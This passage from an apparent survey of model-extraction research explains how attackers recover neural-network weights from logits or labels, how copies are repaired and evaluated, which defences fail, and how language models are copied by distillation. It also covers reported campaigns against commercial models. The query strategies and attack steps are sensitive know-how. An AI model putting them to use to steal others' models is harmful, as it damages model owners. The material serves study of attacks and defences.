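The attack assumes that the victim returns its logits as 64-bit numbers, which carry about 16 significant digits. Unrounded probabilities would contain nearly the same information, because the log of the ratio of two classes' probabilities equals the difference between their logits. Rounding is far more harmful here than in logistic regression. If the output has a slope of 2 and the attacker takes a step of 0.00001, the output changes by 0.00002, which disappears when the service rounds to four decimals. A larger step would change the output enough to survive rounding, but it might cross another unit's bend. Jagielski and colleagues acknowledge that returning only labels, or slightly altering the scores, defeats their attack.

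Extracting the weights would be much easier if the service returned gradients, since the attacker could read each slope from one answer. According to *SoK*, Milli and colleagues proved that extracting a network with $h$ hidden units then takes on the order of $h\log h$ queries, regardless of how many inputs it has. Without gradients, the number of queries grows in proportion to the number of weights.

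### How close the copies came

Jagielski and colleagues trained five victims of each size on MNIST digits and compared the copies' labels with the victims' on the test set. They then repaired some of the copies by training them further.

| Parameters | Victim's accuracy | Queries | Fidelity from solving alone | Fidelity after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12,500 | 94.3% | 151,000 | 100% | not reported |
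| 25,000 | 95.6% | 301,000 | 100% | not reported |
| 50,000 | 97.2% | 602,000 | 100% | 100% |
| 100,000 | 97.7% | 1.2 million | 99.98% | 100% |
| 200,000 | 98.0% | 2.4 million | not reported | 99.95% |
| 400,000 | 98.3% | 4.8 million | not reported | 99.31% |

The attack took about 12 queries per parameter at every size. A thief who wanted only accuracy could use queries much more efficiently. When Jagielski and colleagues attacked the ImageNet classifier with 193 million parameters by having it label 10% of the training images, they used slightly fewer queries than the smallest of these attacks did.

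The victim's task made no difference, because the attacker chooses inputs for what they reveal about the weights and doesn't need photographs or digits. Networks this simple perform badly on CIFAR-10, and victims with 49,000, 98,000 and 196,000 parameters were 29.2%, 34.2% and 40.3% accurate. Jagielski and colleagues still copied all three with 100% fidelity on the test set. The least accurate victim misclassified about 7,080 of the 10,000 test images, and its copy gave the same wrong label for each one. By comparison, the substitutes that Oliynyk and colleagues trained typically copied between a fifth and half of a far more accurate victim's errors.

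### Numerical error and its repair

Larger victims were harder to copy because of occasional numerical errors. Roughly one in 10,000 slope estimates was wrong, and each error produced a wrong weight. A single wrong weight does little direct harm, since it matters only when its pixel isn't blank, but the attacker also uses the weights to compute the unit's bias. If one weight comes out as 2.1 instead of 2, and its pixel has the value 3 at the bend, the bias will be off by 0.3. That error affects the unit's input for every image, even when the pixel is blank.

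Jagielski and colleagues corrected this by combining solving with training. They kept the recovered first-layer weights $\hat A$ and biases $\hat B$ fixed, and used gradient descent to find a correction $W_0$ to the biases and a new last layer, $W_1$ and $W_2$, that best matched the victim's outputs:

$$\min_{W_0,W_1,W_2}\;\mathbb{E}_x\big\|f(x)-\big(W_1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\hat A x+\hat B+W_0)+W_2\big)\big\|$$

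For a network with 128 hidden units and ten classes, this leaves only 1,418 numbers to train, instead of 100,000 or more. Training alone tends to reach a different solution from the victim's, but here the recovered weights tightly limit how far its solution can differ. In the worst reported case, the repair raised the fidelity of a copy with 128 hidden units from 80% to 99.75%.

That case doesn't fit the averages in the table. An MNIST network with 128 hidden units has about 100,000 parameters. If one of the five copies of that size had only 80% fidelity, their average could be at most 96%. The copy may have come from another run or from CIFAR-10, where 128 hidden units give about 393,000 parameters. The repair clearly helped, but the paper doesn't show how often solving alone fails this badly.

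### When accuracy and fidelity coincide

An exact copy has the victim's accuracy, so for this kind of attack the two goals coincide. A thief who wants an accurate model benefits only if the victim is accurate. A perfect copy of the 29.2% accurate classifier is almost worthless for resale, and anyone could train a better one on CIFAR-10's public labels. The victim's inaccuracy doesn't matter to an attacker who wants to fool it or study its faults, and adversarial examples made on near-exact copies transferred every time.

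A copy's accuracy can differ from the victim's by at most the share of inputs on which the two disagree, so a nearly exact copy must be about as accurate as its victim. The repaired copies of the 400,000-parameter MNIST victims disagreed with them on 0.69% of test images, so the copies' average accuracy must lie between about 97.6% and 99.0%. With 80% fidelity, the accuracy gap could be as large as 20 percentage points.

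Rounding, numerical errors and a wrong guess about the type of model make the substitute disagree with the victim in ways unrelated to the true labels. These disagreements lower fidelity but can raise or lower accuracy.

An attacker who has recovered the victim's weights can also deliberately make the copy differ from the victim by training it further on true labels. If this raised the copy's accuracy from 29.2% to 35%, its fidelity could be at most 94.2%. An attacker who wants both accuracy and fidelity is therefore best off keeping the exact copy to study the victim and training a second copy for use.

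Exact recovery isn't always possible, even with perfect outputs. Jagielski and colleagues construct a small network that outputs zero everywhere except in one tiny region. If inputs in that region must have particular values at four pixels, and each pixel has 256 possible values, finding the region can take about 256⁴, or 4.3 billion, queries. A copy that always outputs zero would match this victim on all but about one in 4.3 billion random inputs. Its fidelity would look perfect in any ordinary test, although the two models are not functionally equivalent.

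### Deeper networks

A second hidden layer makes every step harder. The attacker can no longer tell from a bend alone which layer it comes from, controls the deeper units only through the earlier ones, and finds that errors in the recovered first layer grow in the next. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020) treat the parameters like the secret key of a cipher that an attacker can test with chosen inputs. They recover the first layer, use it to compute what the next layer receives, and then attack the remaining layers as if they were a shallower network.

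They assumed that the attacker knows the architecture, can send any input and sees the output with 64-bit precision. Their victim models had a single numerical output, so there were no class labels to compare. They measured the largest error in any weight and calculated an upper limit on the difference between the two models' outputs, instead of measuring accuracy or label fidelity.

| Units in each layer, from input to output | Parameters | Queries | Largest output error | Largest weight error |
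|---|---|---|---|---|
| 784, 128, 1 | 100,480 | 3.0 million | 4 × 10⁻⁸ | 1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 80, 40, 20, 1 | 4,020 | 371,000 | 7 × 10⁻¹³ | 1 × 10⁻¹² |
| 40, 20, 10, 10, 1 | 1,110 | 228,000 | 9 × 10⁻⁸ | 7 × 10⁻⁹ |

This is a much stricter test than agreement on labels. Carlini and colleagues applied it to the earlier attack of Jagielski and colleagues, on a victim with 784 inputs and 128 hidden units, and found a largest output error of about 34 and a largest weight error of about 0.3. Yet the same attack had reached 99.98% fidelity on digit classifiers of that size. An output error lowers fidelity only if it changes which class scores highest on a test image, and the worst errors may occur on inputs that look nothing like digits.

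Later work made the attack faster and extended it to deep networks trained on real data. According to Ito and colleagues, a 2024 attack was the first whose running time grows polynomially with the size of the network, meaning no faster than some fixed power of it, and a 2026 attack was the first to completely recover trained deep networks. Both attacks require logits.

### Deep networks from labels alone

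Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, presented the first attack that can in theory produce a functionally equivalent copy of a ReLU network from hard labels. They report extracting a network with 100,000 parameters in several hours on one processor core. But according to *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024), their victims had only two classes and at most four hidden units. A network that small can still have 100,000 weights if each of the four units takes 25,000 inputs, so the number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a victim is to solve.

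The polynomial-time attack works on larger networks by following the boundary between two classes. In a ReLU network, this boundary consists of flat pieces and bends where a hidden unit switches on or off. Each bend partly reveals that unit's weights, and several bends from the same unit determine them up to scale and sign. The attacker then finds the sign by moving along the boundary in both directions to see which way the next layer reacts sooner.

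According to Ito and colleagues, the researchers behind this attack had access to the victims' internal values whenever they tested the walking step on trained networks. The researchers later added a demonstration that used only labels, but its victim was an artificial network with three hidden layers of 32 units, whose weights they had chosen to make the signs easy to find.

*Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025), an earlier paper by Ito and colleagues, finds that a single unit that is almost always on can also block the attack, because the attacker needs to see it switch, and this becomes exponentially harder as the network gets deeper. To get around this, they treat a unit that is always on as part of the next layer and infer its weights from the bends that layer produces.

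Ito and colleagues' 2026 attack recovers trained networks from labels alone. It finds the signs by comparing angles between pieces of the boundary, which the attacker has already measured, so this step needs no further queries. The victim networks classified MNIST digits or Fashion-MNIST clothing and had 16 units in each hidden layer. The attacker knew the architecture and could send any input.

| Victim's task | Hidden layers | Queries | Fidelity on random inputs |
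|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 4 | 5.3 billion | 98.477% |
| Digits | 6 | 106 billion | 99.948% |
| Clothing | 4 | 5.3 billion | 100.000% |
| Clothing | 6 | 106 billion | 99.744% |

The attack recovered every unit except those that never or almost never switched on. With each hidden unit's weights rescaled to a length of 1, the largest error was less than 0.00001. But these networks have only about 14,000 parameters each. At Google's 2016 price for queries, copying one with four hidden layers would cost over $2.6 million, and one with six about $53 million.

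Ito and colleagues measured fidelity on random noise rather than on pictures of digits or clothes, and they did not report the copies' accuracy. Agreement on random inputs can overstate agreement on real ones. In one of Tramèr and colleagues' attacks on decision trees, the copy of a spam filter agreed with the victim on 100% of random inputs but on only 87.20% of the test emails, presumably because it lacked branches that random inputs rarely reach. Such a large gap is unlikely for Ito and colleagues' copies because their weight errors are small, but a test on real images would have been an easy way to check.

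Other researchers are improving individual steps. *Normal Alignment* (2026) proposes another way to find the signs from labels and reports how often the method gets them right, which measures weight recovery rather than fidelity. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) removes the need for the attacker to know the architecture in advance.

### Recovered weights without a faithful copy

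Papers that report only the number of recovered weights don't show how well the copy works. Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026), in *Extraction meets Distillation*, measured weight recovery, accuracy and fidelity together. They attacked two CIFAR-10 classifiers, each with 832 units in four hidden layers. One used ordinary ReLU units, which replace negative inputs with zero, and the other used leaky ReLU units, which multiply negative inputs by 0.01. A leaky unit therefore still gives the attacker some information when its input is negative.

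The program could read the victims' gradients, internal values and some of their weights, so this was not a realistic theft. It recovered the direction of each unit's weights, meaning their ratios without their scale or sign. The researchers then estimated the signs and biases, fitted a new last layer to the victim's labels and trained whatever was missing. For comparison, they also trained a substitute on the victim's labels without any recovered weights.

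| Victim | Directions recovered | Victim's accuracy | Copy's accuracy | Copy's fidelity | Fidelity from training alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 60.0% | 51.79% | 46.60% | 56.40% | 50.33% |
| Leaky ReLU | 97.0% | 51.18% | 46.60% | 58.29% | 52.86% |

Recovering 97% of the directions instead of 60% raised fidelity by less than two points and did not raise accuracy. A likely reason is that only about 54% of the signs were correct in either copy, little better than guessing. A unit with the wrong sign switches on exactly when the victim's switches off, and training the last layer can only partly make up for that. Both copies were still five to six points more faithful than the substitutes built by training alone.

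The relationship was reversed on easy artificial data, where one copy agreed with its victim on every evaluation input even though the attack had recovered only 139 of 256 directions. A substitute built by training alone also agreed on every input, because the classes were so well separated that almost any competent model would have given the same labels. Therefore, neither weight recovery nor fidelity on an easy task is enough to show that an attacker has reconstructed the victim.

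### Defences and the gap to larger models

A defender can round the outputs, which hides the small differences the logit-based attacks rely on. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) points out that rounding doesn't stop every attack, because some need only labels. But it can force an attacker to make far more queries, as the billions used in Ito and colleagues' experiments show.

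The same paper breaks TraintoDefend, which it describes as the only defence previously thought to work against cryptanalytic extraction. TraintoDefend trains the victim so that different units have similar weights, which makes it hard to tell which unit caused which bend. The new attack sorts the bends using a method that accounts for this similarity. The attack assumes that the attacker sees the complete numerical output, so the result doesn't show that the defence would fail if the service returned only labels.

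Large models have some unintended protection. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) notes that the polynomial-time attacks typically assume 64-bit arithmetic and relatively small or simple networks, often with layers that narrow towards the output. It concludes that the attacks don't apply to the larger image classifiers it studies, which compute with 16-bit numbers. These numbers carry only three or four significant digits, so the victim's rounding hides many of the small changes in slope that the attacker needs to measure.

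## When the victim is a language model

Language models are far larger than any network whose weights researchers have fully computed from its answers, so an attacker who wants one has to train a copy on the text it generates. For classifiers, fidelity is defined by whether two models give the same label. That definition doesn't fit text, because two models can give the same answer in different words, such as "The answer is 112" and "Robin has 112 pieces of gum."

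### A victim that disagrees with itself

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the service usually draws the next one at random according to those probabilities. Diao, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling*, write the result as

$$x = G(q,\epsilon)$$

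where $q$ is the query, $\epsilon$ is the randomness and $G$ is a fixed function. The same query with a different $\epsilon$ usually gets a different text.

Suppose an answer has 100 tokens and the model gave each of them a probability of 95%. The chance that a second draw repeats the answer word for word is $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%, so even an exact copy of the victim would almost never reproduce its text. As with classifiers that answer at random, a tester needs to know how often the victim repeats its own answers before judging the copy. The tester can remove the randomness with greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, but this examines only one of the many texts the model might write.

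Researchers compare the two models' outputs in three main ways. If a question has a definite answer, such as a number or a multiple-choice option, they can check whether the final answers match, whatever the wording. Of the three, this is closest to fidelity as measured for classifiers. Two models' wrong answers often match by luck on a multiple-choice test but rarely do when the answer is a number in free-form maths, so a shared wrong number is better evidence of copying.

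A tester who can see both models' token probabilities can compare those instead, usually with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_k q_k\log\frac{q_k}{p_k}$$

Here $q_k$ and $p_k$ are the probabilities that the victim and the substitute give to token $k$. The divergence is zero only if the two sets of probabilities are identical. An attacker who receives only text can't calculate the divergence.

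The third method scores how similar the two texts are. BLEU counts the short word sequences they share. BERTScore uses a separate language model to match each word in one text with the word closest in meaning in the other, so synonyms count as partial matches.

Text similarity can rank pairs of answers in the opposite order from classifier fidelity, as two examples in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* show. In one problem, 185 of 310 students suggested mashed potatoes and the rest suggested bacon. The student model subtracted 185 from 310, while the teacher set up the equation $185+x=310$ and solved it. Both got 125, but their texts scored 0.13 for fidelity. The other problem was to find how many pieces of gum are in 28 packages of four. Both models wrote that they had to multiply 28 by 4, but the teacher got 112 and the student got 56, and their texts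 scored 0.79.

### How a victim's mistake reaches the copy

*ErrOPD* (Li, Jiang et al., 2026) planted a mistake in several teachers and tracked whether students picked it up. The task was to score eight items, such as products in a shop, and return the scores as a list. The researchers trained the teachers to end the list after the seventh item in about a fifth of their answers. The students did this at most once in 808 answers beforehand.

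When the researchers trained students on text the teachers had written, as an attacker would, the students' rate of ending the list early rose by 19 to 23 percentage points. The teachers' rate was 19% to 22%, so the students had learned to make the mistake about as often as the teachers made it.

A substitute classifier tends to correct a victim's scattered mistakes because it always gives the most likely label. A language model that samples its tokens keeps making a rare mistake at about the rate in its training data, but with greedy decoding it behaves like the classifier. The planted teachers' greedy answers were all complete lists, and the inherited error did not appear in greedy tests of the Qwen3 students (Qwen is Alibaba's model family). The same copy can therefore repeat a victim's error or correct it, depending on whether the tester uses sampling or greedy decoding.

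The training method also matters. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answers and the teacher scores every token. This requires the teacher's probabilities, so an attacker who sees only text can't use it directly. Li and colleagues compared minimising the divergence $D(q\,\|\,p)$ from the teacher's probabilities $q$ to the student's $p$ (forward KL) with minimising $D(p\,\|\,q)$ (reverse KL). After 42 training steps, forward KL had raised the rate of early endings by 13 to 23 points, and reverse KL by less than 0.05 points.

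For a choice between the error and the correct continuation, let $q$ and $p$ now be the teacher's and the student's probability of making the error. The pressure on the student to adopt it is proportional to

$$q-p \;\;\text{(forward)}\qquad\qquad p(1-p)\left(\log\frac{q}{1-q}-\log\frac{p}{1-p}\right)\;\;\text{(reverse)}$$

If the teacher makes the error 20% of the time and the student 0.07%, the forward pressure is about 0.2 and the reverse pressure about 0.004. The factor $p$ makes reverse KL slow to teach anything the student almost never does. Li and colleagues warn that the formula predicts which method passes on the error but not how quickly. When they trained for five times as long with reverse KL, three of eight Qwen3 students adopted the error, so reverse KL delays copying but doesn't reliably prevent it.

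### Six attacks under the same conditions

*Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared six ways to copy a language model from its text alone. The victim was Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which has 70 billion parameters, and every substitute started as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a smaller model from the same family. Each attack could send 1,000 queries. Four of the attacks drew on a shared pool of queries, of which 80% were ordinary user requests and the rest were questions on subjects such as maths, science and common sense.

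The researchers measured capability as average accuracy on six public tests: ARC-Challenge (school science), HellaSwag (completing descriptions of everyday events), MMLU (knowledge of many subjects), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), WinoGrande (working out what a word refers to) and GSM8K (school maths). They measured fidelity as the BERTScore between the two models' responses to 3,000 other prompts, and used greedy decoding for the victim. They rescaled BERTScore so that unrelated texts score about 0 and identical texts score 1.

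| Attack | How it trains the substitute | Accuracy | Text similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| SODA | Copies full responses, then learns to prefer the victim's to its own | 61.12% | 0.338 |
| SeqKD | Copies full responses | 61.10% | 0.337 |
| Model Leeching | Copies only the answer, extracted from each response | 61.05% | 0.073 |
| QEDKS | Copies full responses to questions it generates, including follow-ups | 59.10% | 0.349 |
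| LoRD | Repeatedly compares its own attempts with the victim's responses | 57.41% | 0.289 |
| GAD | Learns to fool a second network that tells the two models' responses apart | 55.80% | 0.148 |

QEDKS had the highest text similarity but only the fourth-highest accuracy. Model Leeching was within 0.1 points of the best accuracy but had by far the lowest similarity. Liu and colleagues explain that Model Leeching can learn to solve the victim's tasks without learning to write like the victim, because it trains on bare answers.

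The result for Model Leeching is much firmer than the one for QEDKS. In a later experiment with the same models and budget, a SeqKD substitute scored 58.29% for accuracy and 0.374 for similarity, compared with 61.10% and 0.337 here. These differences are larger than QEDKS's lead in similarity over SODA and SeqKD and its deficit in accuracy, but far too small to explain Model Leeching's similarity score of 0.073.

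The researchers also tried smaller and larger budgets for four of the attacks. Each cell gives accuracy, then text similarity.

| Attack | 100 queries | 1,000 queries | 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| SODA | 60.86% / 0.344 | 61.12% / 0.338 | 61.44% / 0.159 |
| SeqKD | 60.70% / 0.343 | 61.10% / 0.337 | 60.54% / 0.139 |
| Model Leeching | 61.68% / 0.337 | 61.05% / 0.073 | 56.30% / −0.009 |
| QEDKS | 59.88% / 0.350 | 59.10% / 0.349 | 57.69% / 0.350 |

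After only 100 queries, all four substitutes were about equally similar to the victim, and none improved noticeably with more. Most of this similarity was therefore probably there before the attack, since the substitute and victim models come from the same developer. Liu and colleagues give no scores for the untrained substitute, so their benchmark can rank the attacks but can't show how much similarity each attack added.

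The sharp fall for SeqKD and SODA at 10,000 queries came from the substitutes starting to repeat themselves, rather than from disagreement with the victim. The share of four-word sequences that repeat within a SeqKD response rose from 12% to 46%. The substitutes' accuracy barely changed, partly because five of the six tests require no writing. In those tests, the researchers check which of the given options has the highest probability under the model.

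### Whether similar text means fidelity

Liu and colleagues ran another experiment that separates wording from content. Some owners hide statistical marks in their model's text so that they can recognise a copy trained on it. The researchers tried to remove these marks by using a program to paraphrase the victim's responses before training a SeqKD substitute on them. With one marking method, paraphrasing cut the substitute's similarity to the victim from 0.376 to 0.167 but lowered its accuracy only from 56.31% to 56.17%. With the other two methods, similarity also fell by more than half, and accuracy fell by 2.0 and 3.6 points. The similarity score had therefore mostly measured the victim's way of writing.

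Rescaling the score doesn't solve this problem. Like the correction for chance agreement between classifiers, it adjusts for a baseline, but that baseline comes from unrelated texts. It should come from another competent model that answered the same prompts without training on the victim's responses. A similarity of 0.34 therefore doesn't mean that the substitute copied 34% of the victim's behavior.

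Liu and colleagues also counted how often various models chose the same option as the victim on 508 multiple-choice questions. This measure is much closer to classifier fidelity, although they used it to judge a method for detecting stolen models. The victim was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, and the substitutes started as Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family that had not yet been trained to follow instructions.

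| Model | Same option as the victim |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, before any attack | 27.8% |
| SeqKD substitute | 25.2% |
| SODA substitute | 25.4% |
| QEDKS substitute | 46.7% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, from another developer | 36.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the developer's own version | 70.5% |

Two of the three attacks slightly lowered the substitute's agreement with the victim. Only QEDKS raised it, and its substitute still agreed with the victim far less often than a model that Alibaba itself had trained to follow instructions. An owner who took high agreement as proof of theft would have accused Alibaba's model rather than the substitute.

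QEDKS also produced the most accurate of these three substitutes, at 63.34% compared with about 57.7% for the others, and its substitute's text was the most similar to the victim's. The split between capability and fidelity in the Llama experiment is therefore not a general rule. QEDKS may have helped more here because the substitute couldn't yet follow instructions when training began.

Text similarity is a reasonable measure for an attacker who wants to imitate a victim's style. It is a poor measure for an attacker who wants to find the victim's errors, because a single changed number hardly affects the score. Comparing final answers is better for finding errors, and counting matches separately on the questions the victim gets wrong is better still.

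### Agreement and performance in distillation

*On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* tested whether students that agree more with their teachers also perform better. The researchers used models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with students of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and teachers of 3 to 14 billion. They tried three distillation methods and tested the students on 19 tasks: six in maths, eight in common sense and five in following instructions.

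Distillation helped small students most. It raised the average maths score of the smallest Qwen student by 10.4 points and that of the largest by only 0.2. For the 14 tasks with definite answers, the rank correlation between agreement with the teacher and student performance ranged from −0.63 to 0.21. Only two correlations were statistically significant, and both were negative. Correlations between performance and the BLEU similarity of the models' written reasoning were weak, from −0.25 to 0.30.

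The researchers suggest that effective students produce different outputs from their teachers. But "performance" here must mean the improvement from distillation, because when the teacher is nearly always right, agreement with it can't fall as a student's raw accuracy rises. On MultiArith, the maths test with the correlation of −0.63, the 14-billion-parameter teacher was 96.17% accurate. A student with 85% accuracy must agree with it on 81% to 89% of problems, and a student with 97% accuracy must agree with it on 93% to 99%.

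A simpler explanation for the negative correlation is that large students already solve most of the problems before distillation, so they agree with the teacher often and have little left to gain. The correlation compares different students, so it doesn't show whether a given student would do better by following its teacher more closely. When the smallest Qwen student learned from the largest teacher, its agreement on MultiArith rose from 73.67% to 84.67%, and its accuracy rose from 76.17% to at least 86.17% with every method. Both scores should rise when the teacher is much better than the student, as they did for image classifiers.

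The researchers also tested how precise the teacher's signals need to be by adding random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to its logits before distillation. At $\sigma=1$, the noise typically changes the ratio between two tokens' probabilities by a factor of about four, yet the loss was modest, such as 3.6% for a student with 1.5 billion parameters. At $\sigma=5$, the smallest student's maths score fell from 55.87% to 5.85%. Common-sense scores fell less, with one student's dropping from 78.94% to 51.76%.

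The collapse is expected because the vocabulary has roughly 150,000 tokens, so at nearly every step the noise raises some irrelevant token's logit by more than $4\sigma$. At $\sigma=5$ that is over 20, enough to put nonsense ahead of the right word. At $\sigma=1$ the right word usually stays ahead if the teacher gave it a high probability. Students can therefore gain most of the benefit without accurate copies of the teacher's probabilities. This test measured only performance, so it doesn't show how much agreement with the teacher the students lost.

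### What the copiers of commercial models want

Those accused of copying commercial language models seem to want capability. In its February 2026 statement, Anthropic said that the three campaigns it had detected focused on coding, using software tools, and agentic reasoning, in which a model plans and carries out a task in several steps. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, the Chinese laboratory redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Mixing in the new model's answers would have spoiled an attempt to copy the old model faithfully.

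According to a September 2026 advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI, the Chinese company DeepSeek copied from 12 models in four families: Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok. A substitute can't be faithful to all of them on questions where they disagree.

These accusations come from interested parties, and China's commerce ministry rejects them as having no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026). The American agencies call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy, but Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* calls the effect of the reported campaigns "very mixed" and DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges quite small. The dispute is mainly about how much the copying helped, and neither side suggests the companies wanted to reproduce the victim models' mistakes.

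### Filtering answers and training beyond the victim

Someone who copies a model for its capability has good reason to discard the victim's wrong answers, because a substitute tends to learn them. *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026), a study of particle-physics classifiers, found that in all 30 pairs tested, the distilled student repeated more of its teacher's mistakes than the same student trained without a teacher.

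Filtering is easy in maths and programming because the copier can compare a maths answer with a known solution or run a program against a set of tests, and keep only the responses that pass. If the victim solves 800 of 1,000 problems, the substitute trains only on those 800 correct responses. Filtering also protects against sabotage. The American agencies recommend that companies subtly alter their responses to suspected copiers, and say that the copiers already use "sophisticated quality evaluation frameworks" to detect these changes.

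Filtering doesn't necessarily lower overall fidelity. The substitute loses examples of the victim's errors, so it should copy fewer of them, but it may also learn more of the victim's correct answers. *How to Turn an Attention Neural Network into an Interpretable Hard-Logic Predicate* (2026) reports a small test in which logical circuits imitated two language models that classify tweets. The circuits learned either from all the training tweets or only from those the imitated model had classified correctly. Filtering raised agreement with the model on new tweets by 0.4 to 1.7 points in all four comparisons, and raised accuracy in three. But when a simpler classifier based on word counts imitated one of the models, filtering raised its accuracy by 1.2 points and lowered its agreement by 0.9. The changes are small, the figures come from one training run per setting, and the copies were far simpler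 than a stolen language model would be.

Accuracy and fidelity conflict more if the copier continues with reinforcement learning, in which the substitute attempts problems itself and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. If the reward depends on a known solution or a set of tests, the victim's answers no longer affect the training. Suppose the victim solves 80% of a set of problems and this training brings the substitute to 95%. The substitute must have corrected at least three quarters of the victim's errors, so its fidelity can't exceed 85%. According to Anthropic, some copiers used Claude to generate tens of thousands of tasks for this kind of training, which uses the victim's problems but not its answers.

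Reinforcement learning can still pass on the victim's faults if the victim grades the responses. Anthropic says that DeepSeek had Claude score responses against written criteria and used it as a reward model, meaning that its scores supplied the rewards for training. A substitute trained this way learns to write what Claude rates highly, including wrong answers that Claude scores as correct. Comparing the two models' answers might not reveal this, because the substitute has learned the victim's judgement and may never have been trained on the victim's own answers.
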